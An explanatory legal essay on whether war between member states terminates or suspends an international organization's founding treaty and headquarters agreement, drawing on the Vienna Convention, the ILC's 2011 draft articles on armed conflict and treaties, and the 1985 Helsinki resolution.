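# What war between members does to an international organization's founding treaty and headquarters agreement

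## The legal question and the evidence that bears on it

States create an international organization through a *founding treaty*, which lawyers call the constituent instrument. It sets up the organization's organs, gives them powers, and settles who the members are. The Charter of the United Nations is the best-known example. Many organizations then make a second treaty, the *headquarters agreement*, with the state where they have their seat (the *host state*). This agreement covers premises, immunities and services, as in the arrangement that the United Nations and Switzerland made in 1946 for the UN's offices in Geneva.

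War between two members puts an international organization's founding treaty and headquarters agreement in doubt. The staff of a shared laboratory or postal system, for example, need to know whether the warring governments are still bound to run it together and whether the host state may close the building. Proposals for a *joint AI body*, an organization through which states, some of them rivals, would develop frontier artificial intelligence together, raise the same problem.

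States make a founding treaty with one another, whereas a headquarters agreement is between the host state and the organization. The organization can be a party because the law treats it as a person distinct from its members. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, reached that conclusion unanimously about the United Nations in a 1949 advisory opinion, *Reparation for Injuries*. According to a survey in the 1963 yearbook of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying and developing international law, even organizations whose founding treaties did not grant them the power to make treaties had concluded headquarters agreements. So a host state that goes to war with another member is not at war with the organization, the other party to its headquarters agreement.

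### Terms for the states and for what can happen to a treaty

A *belligerent* is a state that is party to an armed conflict, as Iran and Iraq were from 1980 to 1988. A *third state* is a party to the treaty that is not party to the conflict. Venezuela was one in that war: it had founded OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, together with both belligerents and two other states. (The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that holds the general rules about treaties, uses "third State" for something else, a state outside the treaty altogether. Anyone who goes on to read the sources should watch for this.)

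*Termination* ends a treaty for all its parties. If two states agree to end an extradition treaty, for example, neither has to hand over suspects under it any more. Under article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, termination does not affect rights and obligations already created by performing the treaty, so a party must still pay any debt it incurred under it.

*Suspension* pauses the duty to perform a treaty but does not end the treaty. For example, two neighbouring states might stop exchanging river data during a war and resume when peace returns. In the meantime, article 72 bars the parties from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), from which states negotiated the Convention, describe the legal tie between the parties as intact during suspension.

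*Withdrawal* is one party's departure from a treaty that continues for the others, as when the United States left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984. A government has to choose to withdraw, so the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) does not list withdrawal among the things that war might bring about automatically. If a treaty has no exit clause, article 56 of the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only where the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

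### Three questions that people run together

"Did the organization survive the war?" sounds like one question, and it hides three:

- Is the founding treaty in force?
- Do the enemies remain members?
- Can the organs still work?

A war between members can lead to one state's removal while the founding treaty stays in force and the organization keeps working, as happened at the Council of Europe in 2022. Russia and Ukraine were both members when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February. On 16 March the Committee of Ministers, the organization's governing body, decided that Russia ceased to be a member from that day. The founding treaty of 1949 remained in force among the other members, including Ukraine, and the organs continued to meet.

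Two enemies could also both keep their seats in a council that can act only by unanimity, with each blocking whatever the other supports. The council then couldn't pass a budget, even though the treaty was in force and the membership list was complete. Most evidence bears on only one of the three questions. For example, a wartime list of members is good evidence of membership but almost no evidence of whether anybody could meet.

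### The gap in the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention's drafters deliberately left open how war affects treaties. Under article 73, nothing in the Convention prejudges any question about a treaty that may arise from "the outbreak of hostilities between States".

The omission dates from 1963, when the International Law Commission, by its own later account, decided to leave the effect of hostilities out of its draft on the law of treaties. The Commission recognized that war might raise problems of both termination and suspension. Any study of the subject would have had to consider how the UN Charter's rules on the threat or use of force affect the legality of the particular war.

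By 1966 the International Law Commission had a further reason for leaving war out of its draft articles on treaties. It now considered an outbreak of hostilities "an entirely abnormal condition" whose consequences did not belong among rules for normal relations between states, though it conceded that war may in practice prevent the parties from applying a treaty. Its draft article expressly reserved questions of state succession and state responsibility but deliberately did not mention war. The governments that met at Vienna to turn the draft into a convention disagreed and added hostilities to the reservation.

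The reservation in article 73 matters because article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave or suspend it, only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention. Without the reservation, a lawyer could have argued that war is not a ground for any of these, since the Convention does not list it. The reservation leaves the question to international law outside the Convention. The Commission returned to the subject in 2004 and produced 18 draft articles in 2011.

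The Convention does settle what happens when belligerents break off diplomatic relations, as they usually do. Under article 63, the break does not affect the treaties between them except where diplomatic relations are indispensable for applying those treaties. Such relations would seldom be indispensable in an organization, since delegates can meet in its organs without either state keeping an embassy in the other's capital.

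### Three general exits that a state at war may try

A belligerent may also use the grounds that the Convention offers any party in peacetime. In *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, an introductory note for the United Nations, Caflisch confirms that the 2011 articles leave these grounds available. Three of these grounds are relevant to war, and each is narrower than it first appears.

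Article 60 deals with *material breach*, meaning either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a bilateral treaty, the injured party may invoke the breach to terminate or suspend the treaty. A founding treaty normally has many parties, and the injured state then has fewer options. If the breach specially affects it, it may suspend the treaty in its own relations with the wrongdoer. Termination, whether towards the wrongdoer alone or for everybody, requires the unanimous agreement of all the other parties. The International Law Commission explained this restriction by the interests of the parties not involved in the dispute. If a treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of every other, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. The Commission had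 disarmament treaties in mind, where a state that kept its obligations to the innocent parties could not protect itself against the one that was arming.

A state under attack can rely only on a breach of the treaty in question. An invasion violates the UN Charter, but whether it also violates the founding treaty of a fisheries commission depends on that treaty's text. A treaty about catch quotas may contain no obligation that an invasion would breach.

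*Impossibility of performance*, under article 61, requires the permanent disappearance or destruction of an object indispensable for executing the treaty. The Commission's examples were physical, such as an island sinking, a river drying up, or a dam or hydro-electric plant being destroyed. A temporary impossibility justifies only suspension, and the Commission wanted suspension to be the ordinary result unless the loss was clearly permanent. It also admitted that there were few examples in state practice. A missile strike might qualify if it destroyed the single machine an organization was built around. An organization that lost the use of its meeting rooms for two years would have a case for suspension at best.

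That leaves *fundamental change of circumstances*, article 62, which sounds as if somebody had written it for war. The conditions are cumulative:

1. The change affects circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
2. It is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
5. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

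The article does not apply to a treaty that establishes a boundary. The drafters put the rule in the negative (a party may *not* invoke such a change *unless*) to stress how exceptional it is. They observed in their commentary that national courts had often recognized the principle but had always refused to apply it to the case before them. A joint defence pact between two states that then fight each other might well meet the conditions. It is much harder to see how a war between two members of a forty-member organization would meet them. Peace between those two was probably not an essential basis of the other thirty-eight states' consent, and members owe the same annual contribution as before. If the treaty has a clause about war, the parties also evidently foresaw war.

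Articles 61 and 62 also bar a state from invoking impossibility or changed circumstances that result from its own breach of the treaty or of any other international obligation owed to another party. The 1966 draft applied this bar only to changed circumstances, and the final text extended it to impossibility. A war of aggression is such a breach, so an attacker that destroys the laboratory cannot plead impossibility on that ground, though the victim can. In practice both sides tend to claim self-defence, so the bar's usefulness depends on the available means of deciding who is right.

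None of the three grounds takes effect automatically. Under article 65, a state must notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they reach no settlement within twelve months, any party to the dispute may start a conciliation procedure, which ends in non-binding recommendations. Under article 45, a state that knows the facts and by its conduct accepts that the treaty continues can lose the right to invoke breach or changed circumstances. A belligerent that keeps paying its dues and sending delegates therefore risks losing that right.

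The Convention covers treaties between states, so it does not directly govern a headquarters agreement to which an organization is a party. It does apply to founding treaties, but any relevant rules of the organization take precedence.

### How much each kind of evidence can prove

With the general treaty silent on war, the answer has to come from other material, and that material is of very unequal weight.

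The text of the particular treaty comes first. If it contains a rule for war, that rule binds the parties because they consented to it. The clause is less clear as evidence about other treaties. If twenty treaties all provide for suspension in war, that might be because states regard suspension as the normal rule, or because the drafters expected the treaties to continue unless they provided otherwise.

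State practice, meaning what governments did with their treaties and memberships, counts for more in general law, since it is one half of *custom*, a general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. But a state's motives can be hard to establish. When the International Law Commission reviewed cases in which states had renounced treaties over an alleged breach, it found that many had decided to withdraw for other reasons and used the breach as a pretext. Wartime practice has the same weakness, and silence is even harder to interpret. Two enemies that remained members of an organization for eight years may have believed that the law required it, or may have had more urgent concerns than resigning.

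Courts have to give reasons, so their decisions are easier to interpret than diplomatic conduct. These decisions formally bind only the parties to the case, but lawyers use them as evidence of what the law is. Many of the rulings on war and treaties come from national courts. They do not all agree, and the International Law Commission said that the leading judgments "are not always models of clarity". The Commission had noticed a subtler problem in 1966 in the case law on breach. National courts had affirmed the right to renounce a treaty mostly in cases where their own government had chosen not to exercise that right, so they never had to examine the conditions for using it closely.

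Expert drafts, such as those of the International Law Commission, are easy to overrate because their numbered articles and commentary make them look like legislation. The Commission's members sit as experts and cannot commit any government. International law rests on consent, and under article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, even a finished treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. The Commission also both records existing law and proposes improvements. In its report submitting the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) to the General Assembly, it acknowledged that it was not practicable to sort each provision into one category or the other.

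A draft rule can become binding on states in two ways. States can put it into a treaty and ratify it, as they did with the 1966 draft, which became the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United Nations' online record lists the Convention as in force from 27 January 1980, with 119 parties. The rule can also match custom, which binds even states that have not signed a treaty. Article 38 of the Convention leaves room for this, and the International Court of Justice has held that articles 60 to 62 reflect custom in many respects. The 2011 articles on armed conflict have not become a treaty. According to Caflisch, the General Assembly followed the Commission's recommendation to take note of them and put off deciding what form they should have. The resolution that the Institute of International Law, a private learned society, adopted on the subject at Helsinki in 1985 is not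 a treaty either. If a government objects that it never agreed to a rule in either text, those relying on the rule have to use state practice and court decisions to show that it is binding.

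## The 2011 articles: a test for any treaty in wartime

The 2011 articles do not bind governments by themselves, but they contain the UN legal experts' most detailed test for whether a treaty survives a war. They apply the same test to treaties between states on any subject, including an organization's founding treaty. They do not cover headquarters agreements, because the International Law Commission left the treaty relations of international organizations out of the project.

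### How the Commission arrived at the test

In 2004 the Commission appointed one of its members, the British lawyer Ian Brownlie, as special rapporteur, the person who prepares drafts on a topic for the other members to debate. Brownlie (2005), in *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, found four competing rationales in the existing literature and called the thinking "relatively unsophisticated and incoherent". Some writers held that war breaks off all legal relations, so every treaty lapses. Others held that treaties continue as far as the needs of the war allow. A third group looked to what the parties had intended when they made the treaty. A fourth argued that because states no longer have a general right to go to war, war should not dissolve their treaty obligations.

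Under article 4 of Brownlie's draft, what happened to a treaty in war depended on what the parties intended when they concluded it. Lawyers were to establish that intention with the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties and with regard to the nature and extent of the conflict. The idea came from an article of the early 1920s by Cecil Hurst, who compared treaties with private contracts, which also last as long as the parties meant them to. For example, two states might agree that, if they go to war, each will give the other's citizens some months to leave. Hurst argued that this promise continues in wartime simply because the parties clearly wanted it to, without any need for a general principle about war and treaties.

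French-language textbooks, by contrast, taught a general principle that war ends treaties, with a list of exceptions. Brownlie thought this position contradicted itself, because the principle rested on the idea that war lies outside the law altogether, while the exceptions depended on what the parties had intended. The principle also applied only to bilateral treaties, so it was not truly general. He conceded that state practice gave little explicit support to the intention test either. He defended the test partly on policy grounds, arguing that it fitted the Vienna Convention, avoided a single answer for every treaty, and held states to their promises.

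But most parties to a treaty have no intention about war at all. Members of the International Law Commission argued over this in May 2010, in a debate that fills much of the *Summary record of the 3052nd meeting* (2010). Alain Pellet, from France, called the parties' intention "a pure fiction", because states make treaties when they are on good terms and not contemplating war with each other. He wanted to base the test on the treaty's nature, purpose and subject matter. John Dugard, from South Africa, agreed but saw no reason to leave intention out, since law rests on fictions in some respects. Mahmoud Hmoud, from Jordan, defended intention outright. He said that a treaty has to be interpreted in light of what the parties intended, and that where their intention is unclear, one works it out from the treaty's content.

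A working group under the Swiss lawyer Lucius Caflisch had dropped the word "intention" from the draft as a compromise. Article 4 of the 2008 version, the International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, therefore referred only to the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation and to a set of factors. Caflisch succeeded Brownlie as special rapporteur in 2009 and proposed restoring intention in 2010, but the Commission rejected it for good in 2011. It explained that the idea had divided both governments and its own members, that drafters rarely indicate what they want to happen in war, and that the Vienna conference had preferred an objective test based on the treaty's meaning. It also admitted that interpreting a treaty under the Convention's rules implicitly takes the parties' intention into account.

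The change is small relative to the debate about it. Brownlie would have used the same rules of interpretation to find the parties' intention. He also quoted the British judge Arnold McNair, who believed that tests based on intention and on the treaty's nature would nearly always give the same result, because a treaty's nature is the best evidence of what the parties intended. When the text is silent and interpretation yields nothing, the 2011 version lets lawyers admit this and openly consider the kind of treaty and the kind of war, instead of pretending to have found an intention.

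### The steps in order

Articles 3 to 7 form a sequence, which a hypothetical treaty can illustrate. Ten neighbouring states agree to run direct trains across their borders and share the ticket revenue, and two of them later go to war.

Under article 3, the war does not by itself terminate or suspend the treaty, either between the two belligerents or between each of them and the other eight. The principle comes from the Institut de Droit International's 1985 Helsinki resolution, *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. Under article 2 of the resolution, the outbreak of an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend treaties between the belligerents, and article 5 extends the rule to third states. The Institute adopted article 2 by 33 votes to one, with nine abstentions. Brownlie attributed the resistance to a misunderstanding. Under the article, states could still end a treaty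 because of a war, but the war did not end it automatically.

The Institute's 1985 resolution covers only international conflicts, whereas the Commission's 2011 articles also apply to civil wars with prolonged fighting and to blockades and occupations that meet no armed resistance. The Commission also replaced "outbreak" of a conflict with "existence", so that the rule covers the whole war. This matters because a treaty that is workable in the first months of fighting might become unworkable in the third year.

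Under Article 4, if a treaty contains provisions on its operation in armed conflict, those provisions apply. If the rail treaty provides that traffic between belligerents stops, it stops, and the later articles are needed only if the clause is unclear or covers only part of the treaty. The 2008 draft had a narrower version of this rule further down the list, which covered only treaties that expressly provided for their own continuation.

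If the treaty has no such clause, article 5 calls for the ordinary rules of interpretation. These start from the usual meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and take account of what the parties later agreed and did. Negotiating records are used only to confirm a reading or to settle the meaning when the text is unclear. A duty to run the trains "every day, whatever the circumstances" would suggest that service continues, but a duty on each railway to station its own inspectors in the other countries' depots would be hard to perform between enemies.

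If interpreting the treaty does not settle the question, then under article 6 all relevant factors count. These include the treaty's subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties. They also include the conflict's territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration and, in a civil war, the degree of outside involvement.

In the example, the eight states at peace count in favour of the treaty continuing. The International Law Commission thought that, as a matter of policy, war should have only a mild effect on a treaty with many non-belligerent parties. It also helps if the fighting stays on one border. Caflisch similarly says that air transport agreements may well continue to operate outside the zones of hostilities. But even a small conflict can drastically affect some treaties, for example when low-level fighting in a border region disrupts treaties on border traffic, as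 the Commission noted in 2008.

The Commission did not assign weights to these factors or regard the list as complete, so two competent lawyers could apply article 6 to the same treaty and disagree. It also warned against assuming that a war has the same effect between enemies as between a belligerent and a third state. For the trains, the right answer may therefore be to suspend service across the front line and run it normally everywhere else.

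Article 7 adds an annex listing twelve types of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue during armed conflict "in whole or in part". The list includes treaties on the law of war, boundaries, human rights, the environment, shared rivers and diplomatic relations, and, as item (j), the founding treaties of international organizations. The Commission describes the effect as a set of rebuttable presumptions, so a belligerent that wants to stop applying a human rights treaty has to show why the presumption does not hold. The rail treaty is not clearly on the list. Its defenders might argue that it is a multilateral law-making treaty, a type also listed, but the Commission concedes that "law-making" may be hard to define clearly.

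Governments have disputed the list from the beginning. In 2005 the United States objected that attempts at such broad categories "always seem to fail" and asked for factors instead. The International Law Commission included both, with the factors in article 6 and the list in the annex. Its records show that even Brownlie, who proposed the list, did not agree with every category on it and considered the presumptions weak. Pellet wanted to move the list to the commentary, but Dugard objected that many people read only the articles.

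The evidence behind the list is also uneven. The Commission says the list reflects the available state practice, particularly that of the United States, and the views of several generations of writers. The practice is firm for some types, such as treaties that create permanent regimes, while support for others comes from national courts or from advice that governments gave those courts. The annex includes treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation, yet the Commission's commentary on article 3 uses commercial treaties as its example of treaties that may lapse or be suspended because of their nature. The presumption for that type must therefore be weak.

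### Why there is no presumption of continuity

Members of the Commission disagreed about whether article 3 means that treaties continue in war unless somebody proves otherwise. In 2008 the Commission wrote that its core articles reflected a presumption of continuity. In 2010 Caflisch told his colleagues that it would be incorrect for the article to refer to a presumption, and Pellet agreed. Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez, from Ecuador, still saw a general principle of continuity in article 3. Michael Wood, from the United Kingdom, answered that the principle was only that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty.

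The International Law Commission adopted the narrower view. It explained in 2011 that a presumption of continuity would not necessarily reflect the prevailing position in international law. Such a presumption would also have reversed the project's approach, since the Commission would have had to identify the situations in which treaties do *not* continue, and readers might have drawn unintended conclusions from any it left out. The Commission preferred to remove any assumption that treaties stop and to add several indications of when they continue.

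Some of the state practice in the Commission's commentary supports this caution. In January 1948 the American and British governments set out their views on how the Second World War had affected multilateral treaties of a technical or non-political kind. The United States held that these treaties remained in force, but that the war had ended or suspended their execution between opposing belligerents. Britain held that they were in principle suspended between the belligerents during the war and revived automatically with the peace. Both governments believed that the treaties had survived, but neither believed that enemies had to keep performing them towards each other, so a general presumption of continued operation would have gone further than either view.

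A presumption matters when the arguments are evenly balanced. Suppose the rail treaty does not mention war, interpretation settles nothing and the article 6 factors support both sides. Under a presumption of continuity, the belligerent that wants to stop the trains would lose. Under the 2011 articles, neither side benefits from a presumption unless the treaty belongs to one of the types in the annex. But a treaty that nobody challenges continues, because a state that wants to end or suspend it has to take formal steps. The lack of a presumption therefore matters only after one party has given notice and another has objected.

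### Notice, objection and partial suspension

Article 9 sets out those formal steps. A state that intends to terminate, leave or suspend a treaty because of an armed conflict must notify the other parties or the depositary, the state or organization that keeps the treaty's official records. The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it, unless it names a later date. They can then object "within a reasonable time". The Commission thought a fixed deadline would be somewhat unrealistic in wartime, but that having no time limit would make the procedure ineffective. If nobody objects, the state may go ahead.

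If a party objects, the states concerned must look for a solution by the means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration or a court. The question stays open until they find one. Article 33 lets the parties choose the means, so neither can force the other before a court or an arbitral tribunal unless both have already accepted it. The dispute may well outlast the war. Article 9 preserves any earlier commitment to settle disputes, as far as it still applies in wartime, and the annex includes treaties on peaceful settlement among its types. An arbitration clause agreed in peacetime could therefore be very useful.

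A notice normally affects the whole treaty. Article 11 provides for *separability*, the possibility of suspending or ending some clauses while the rest continues. Unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, three conditions must all hold:

1. The clauses are separable from the rest of the treaty in their application.
2. Acceptance of those clauses was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole.
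3. Continued performance of the rest would not be unjust.

The Commission copied these demanding conditions word for word from article 44 of the Vienna Convention. Suppose one belligerent wants to stop the through trains but keep the revenue-sharing. The other parties may reply that they would never have agreed to share revenue without the trains. If so, the trains were an essential basis of their consent, and the attempt fails. They may also argue that it would be unjust for a state to collect a share of the fares while it blocks the line. This fits the Commission's reading of "unjust", which rules out a separation that creates a significant imbalance to the other parties' detriment.

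Under the Vienna Convention, a state can lose a right by accepting, with knowledge of the facts, that the treaty continues. Article 12 extends this rule to war. The relevant facts include both the war and its practical consequences for the treaty. Since these consequences may take time to appear, the Commission encourages states not to commit themselves until the effects are reasonably clear. This advice is awkward for a member of an international organization, which will be asked to contribute to the budget and attend the next meeting long before then.

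States at war can still make treaties with each other. They conclude armistices and arrange exchanges of personnel, and under article 8 they may also agree to suspend, end or amend an existing treaty. Under article 10, a state that suspends a treaty must still meet any duties it has under customary law. For example, a belligerent that suspends a treaty banning attacks on embassies still may not attack them.

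Article 13 distinguishes between the *revival* and the *resumption* of treaties after a war. Only an agreement can revive a terminated treaty. The parties may also use such an agreement to settle doubtful cases, as the Allies did with Italy in the 1947 peace treaty. A treaty that a belligerent suspended under article 6 can resume more easily, because the factors that justified the suspension cease to apply when the conflict ends. One party can therefore call for resumption without a new agreement. Whether the treaty resumes then depends on the same article 6 factors and on whether other grounds for ending it have arisen in the meantime. Article 11 of the Institut de Droit International's 1985 resolution sets a more direct rule, that a suspended treaty should resume "as soon as possible" unless the parties agree otherwise.

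### Self-defence and the aggressor question

Articles 14 and 15 were meant to distinguish between the belligerents, which the test up to this point treats alike. Under article 14, a state exercising its right of self-defence under the UN Charter may suspend a treaty, wholly or partly, insofar as the treaty's operation is incompatible with the state's defence. A treaty that lets the attacker's military aircraft refuel on the victim's airfields would be an obvious candidate for suspension. It would be much harder to argue that sharing railway revenue prevents a state from defending itself.

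The right also does not allow a state to terminate a treaty, or to suspend one designed for war, such as the Geneva Conventions. It mainly concerns treaties between attacker and victim, although the Commission did not exclude the suspension of a treaty between the victim and a third state.

Article 15, by contrast, bars a state that commits aggression from terminating, withdrawing from or suspending a treaty because of the resulting war if it would benefit from doing so. An aggressor that would not benefit may still try. The Commission took the rule from article 9 of the 1985 resolution, but added withdrawal and limited the bar to the conflict that the aggression caused, so that a state is not still treated as the aggressor in a later, unrelated war.

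The effect of the notice then depends on whether the state that gave it is the aggressor. Article 15 defines aggression by reference to the UN Charter and a definition that the General Assembly adopted in 1974. The International Law Commission looks to the UN Security Council to decide whether a particular state is the aggressor. Until the Council decides, the situation remains "in limbo", in the Commission's words. If the Council finds that the state is the aggressor and the state would benefit from its notice, the notice has no effect unless the treaty has special rules on the matter. If the Council finds that the state is not the aggressor, the ordinary test applies. A judge or arbitrator may assess whether the state would benefit, but the Commission gives courts no comparable role in identifying the aggressor.

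Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a finding. Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its aggression against Ukraine in February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion began. The Commission's commentary on article 15 does not discuss vetoes, but it is fairly clear that when the attacker is a permanent member, or is protected by one, the Council may never make the finding, which would leave the matter unresolved.

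The Commission's commentary gives two conflicting accounts of what an accused state may do before the Security Council has made a finding of aggression. Under one paragraph, the state may use the ordinary articles as long as the Council has made no finding, so a veto would leave article 15 with no effect. Under the next, the state loses the right to suspend from the moment of the aggression, but it can still claim that right by denying the charge, which leaves the matter unresolved.

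A state acting in self-defence can invoke article 14 without waiting for a finding by the Council, which helps a real victim but also helps an attacker that claims to be defending itself. Article 7 of the 1985 resolution guarded against this by making the right to suspend subject to the consequences of any later Council finding that the state was in fact the aggressor. The Commission left that proviso out of article 14, although its commentary requires lawyers to read the article together with those on aggression and on the Council's decisions. The omission probably matters little where a veto is likely, since the proviso depended on a Council finding. In such a war, both sides can suspend treaties in the name of self-defence, and each can object to the other's suspension.

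Article 16 of the 2011 articles leaves Security Council decisions unaffected, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. The Institut de Droit International had already said that a state complying with a Council resolution on a threat to the peace or an act of aggression "shall" end or suspend an incompatible treaty. Article 17 likewise protects the rights and duties of neutral states, which prevail over those in the 2011 articles.

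### The articles at the General Assembly

Caflisch (2011), in *Note on the recommendation to be made to the General Assembly*, did not want governments to turn the articles into a treaty straight away. He thought that much of the text should cause no controversy, because it drew on accepted rules about treaties and the use of force. The exceptions were articles 1 to 7 and the annex, which set out the test itself. He doubted that most states would accept the extension to civil wars, or would bind themselves in advance on how a future war would affect their treaties. He also feared that a failed conference would discredit the Commission's work. In the meantime, he pointed out, states and courts were free to apply the rules without a convention.

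The Commission took his advice, and the General Assembly has kept the question open ever since. In December 2011 it attached the articles to resolution 66/99 and commended them to governments, leaving open whether they would later be adopted. Resolution 69/125, of December 2014, repeated this and asked for written comments before another review in 2017. According to the UN General Assembly's *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page on the 2014 session, several delegations opposed a convention, several others thought the articles could serve as guidelines, and some suggested a working group to develop the text further.

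The 2017 review showed little support for a treaty. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Delegates Question Differences between Effects of Domestic, International Armed Conflict* summarizes the speeches. The African Group and the United States opposed a convention. Russia and Malaysia called one premature, and the Nordic countries saw no immediate need for a conference. Greece wanted the Assembly to consider a convention later. Portugal found the articles generally suitable for a convention but had doubts about civil wars and the position of third states.

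In resolution 72/121, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2017), the UN General Assembly invited states to use the articles "as a reference whenever appropriate". The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote and decided to return to the subject "at an appropriate time", but set no date. The resolution is the latest action listed in the International Law Commission's online guide, *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, which the UN last updated in June 2022. The Assembly can take the subject up again at any time, so anyone who relies on the articles should check for a newer resolution.

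In the 2017 speeches, one of the most widely supported parts of the test was the idea that war does not end a treaty by itself. Bangladesh, El Salvador, Greece, Russia and Uruguay all endorsed it. The United States was more guarded. Speaking on its behalf, Simonoff (2017) said in *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that the articles reflect continuity "when reasonable" and take account of military necessities.

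States agreed much less on the rest. The African Group and Israel wanted general criteria instead of the annex's list of treaty types. Israel added that it can be very hard to identify the aggressor in a long conflict and that the definition of aggression is controversial. Singapore thought that articles 5, 6 and 7 and the annex could count as progressive development, meaning proposals for new law. A government arguing that a war did not automatically end a treaty can therefore point to broad agreement among states, but not if its case depends on the annex.

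## What the codified rules say about founding treaties

Two texts explicitly cover founding treaties. Under article 6 of the Institut de Droit International's 1985 resolution, a treaty establishing an international organization "is not affected" by an armed conflict between any of its parties. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles are much less firm, listing founding treaties in item (j) of the annex among the types presumed to continue "in whole or in part". An organization's lawyer would therefore rely on article 6, since a government that wanted to stop performing could cite the words "in part" in the Commission's text.

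### How far apart the two wordings are

The 1985 resolution's general rule on treaties excludes only automatic (*ipso facto*) effects of war. Article 6, on founding treaties, has no such qualifier, so taken literally it means that war gives a member no ground for ending or suspending a founding treaty, even after formal notice.

A literal reading of article 6 goes too far. In article 4, on provisions that protect people, the Institut de Droit International made an exception for treaties that provide otherwise. Article 6 has no such exception, yet the Institut can hardly have meant to forbid states from writing a founding treaty that provides for its own suspension in wartime. Article 7 also lets a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its defence, with no exemption for founding treaties.

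"Not affected" may also mean only that the treaty continues to exist. According to Santos Vara (2006), in *El efecto de los conflictos armados en los tratados*, the Institute declared in 1912 that war does not affect the *existence* of treaties between belligerents. In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the British lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice reported that the legal committee of the peace conference after the Second World War had recorded a similar view in its minutes. The committee considered that war generally left the "existence and continued validity" of multilateral conventions untouched, although enemies might be unable to apply them to each other while it lasted. If article 6 means no more than that, it is fairly close to item (j).

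The 1912 text also shows that a learned society's declaration may not reflect what states do. Santos Vara points out that it did not match the practice of its time. Under the Treaty of Versailles, bilateral treaties with Germany lapsed unless the victorious states gave notice to keep them. The preamble to the 1985 resolution does acknowledge that state practice is not uniform. The Institute did not rush that resolution. The Institut de Droit International's *Session de Dijon* (1982) lists six sittings on the subject in 1981, four years before the members agreed on a text at Helsinki.

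Item (j) is weaker than article 6 but applies to more conflicts, including a member's war with a non-member and a long civil war inside a member state.

The documents behind the 2011 articles differ on how strong the annex's presumptions are. In *Note on draft article 5 and the annex to the draft articles*, Caflisch (2011) described the listed treaties in May 2011 as having "a very high likelihood" of continuing to apply. In draft commentary dated 11 July, the International Law Commission (2011) called the presumptions "weak and rebuttable". The Commission kept only "rebuttable" in the final version, which it adopted in early August. The members may have wanted a stronger presumption, or they may have thought that "weak" added nothing, so the deletion offers little support for a legal argument.

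The International Law Commission comes close to the Institute's position in its final commentary on item (j), which says that "as a general proposition" armed conflict does not affect founding treaties and cites article 6 in support. The next paragraph leaves several large questions to each organization's own rules. The General Assembly attached the articles and their annex to its 2011 resolution but not the commentary, so a government official who reads only the resolution will miss both points.

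### The comparison with permanent regimes

The Commission argues for item (j) in a single paragraph, number 66 in the commentary on the annex. States establish most international organizations by treaty, and an organization established this way generally has a legal personality separate from its members'. The Commission infers that the organization's position is analogous to that of a permanent regime created by treaty. It concludes that founding treaties generally survive war, since treaties creating permanent regimes do.

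A permanent regime is a lasting arrangement about a territory or a legal status. The Commission's examples include transfers of territory, unions of states, boundaries, the neutralization of a territory, and special rights to use another state's land. The whole argument depends on whether an organization resembles these.

An organization with separate legal personality can own property and employ staff, and it is not itself at war when its members fight each other. Its founding treaty has therefore created more than a set of promises between those members. Personality does not by itself make the organization or its membership permanent. Governments can create a legal person for ten years, and a treaty can let any member leave on a year's notice.

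The comparison with treaties that cede land works best for the creation of an organization. The International Law Commission explains in paragraph 11 that, when one state has ceded land to another, the resulting rights are permanent, not the treaty. Once the states have carried out the transfer, a later war cannot affect it, because nothing remains to be performed. Setting up an organization is similar in this respect, because the legal person already exists by the time the members fight.

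But a founding treaty also requires members to pay contributions, send delegates and admit the organization's staff year after year, whereas a boundary requires very little continuing performance.

Boundary treaties also have a protection that founding treaties lack, an exemption from the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental change of circumstances. The Commission cites this exemption as a sign of boundary treaties' special status, though it admits that the exemption is not directly relevant to war. A state also cannot withdraw from its border by giving notice, while leaving an organization in peacetime is considered normal.

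The limits of the permanent-regime category are uncertain, as the Commission acknowledges in paragraph 12. Its example is treaties of guarantee, in which states undertake to uphold some arrangement. Whether such a treaty survives war depends on its precise object and purpose. Arnold McNair thought that the treaties neutralizing Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg survived war because their object was clearly to create a permanent system or status. By that standard, a lawyer would have to examine what the founders of a particular organization were trying to create. The fact that they created a legal person would not be enough to show that the founding treaty survives war.

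### A universal organization and a small one

The United Nations Charter clearly meets this test for surviving a war between members. It has no end date or withdrawal clause, and nearly every state is a party. One of the UN's main purposes is to settle disputes, so it has most to do when its members are fighting. A treaty on neutrality is similar, since it matters chiefly in wartime. The Commission found "scant evidence" of modern practice contrary to the survival of founding treaties, and said this was particularly true of universal or regional organizations whose mandates include the peaceful settlement of disputes.

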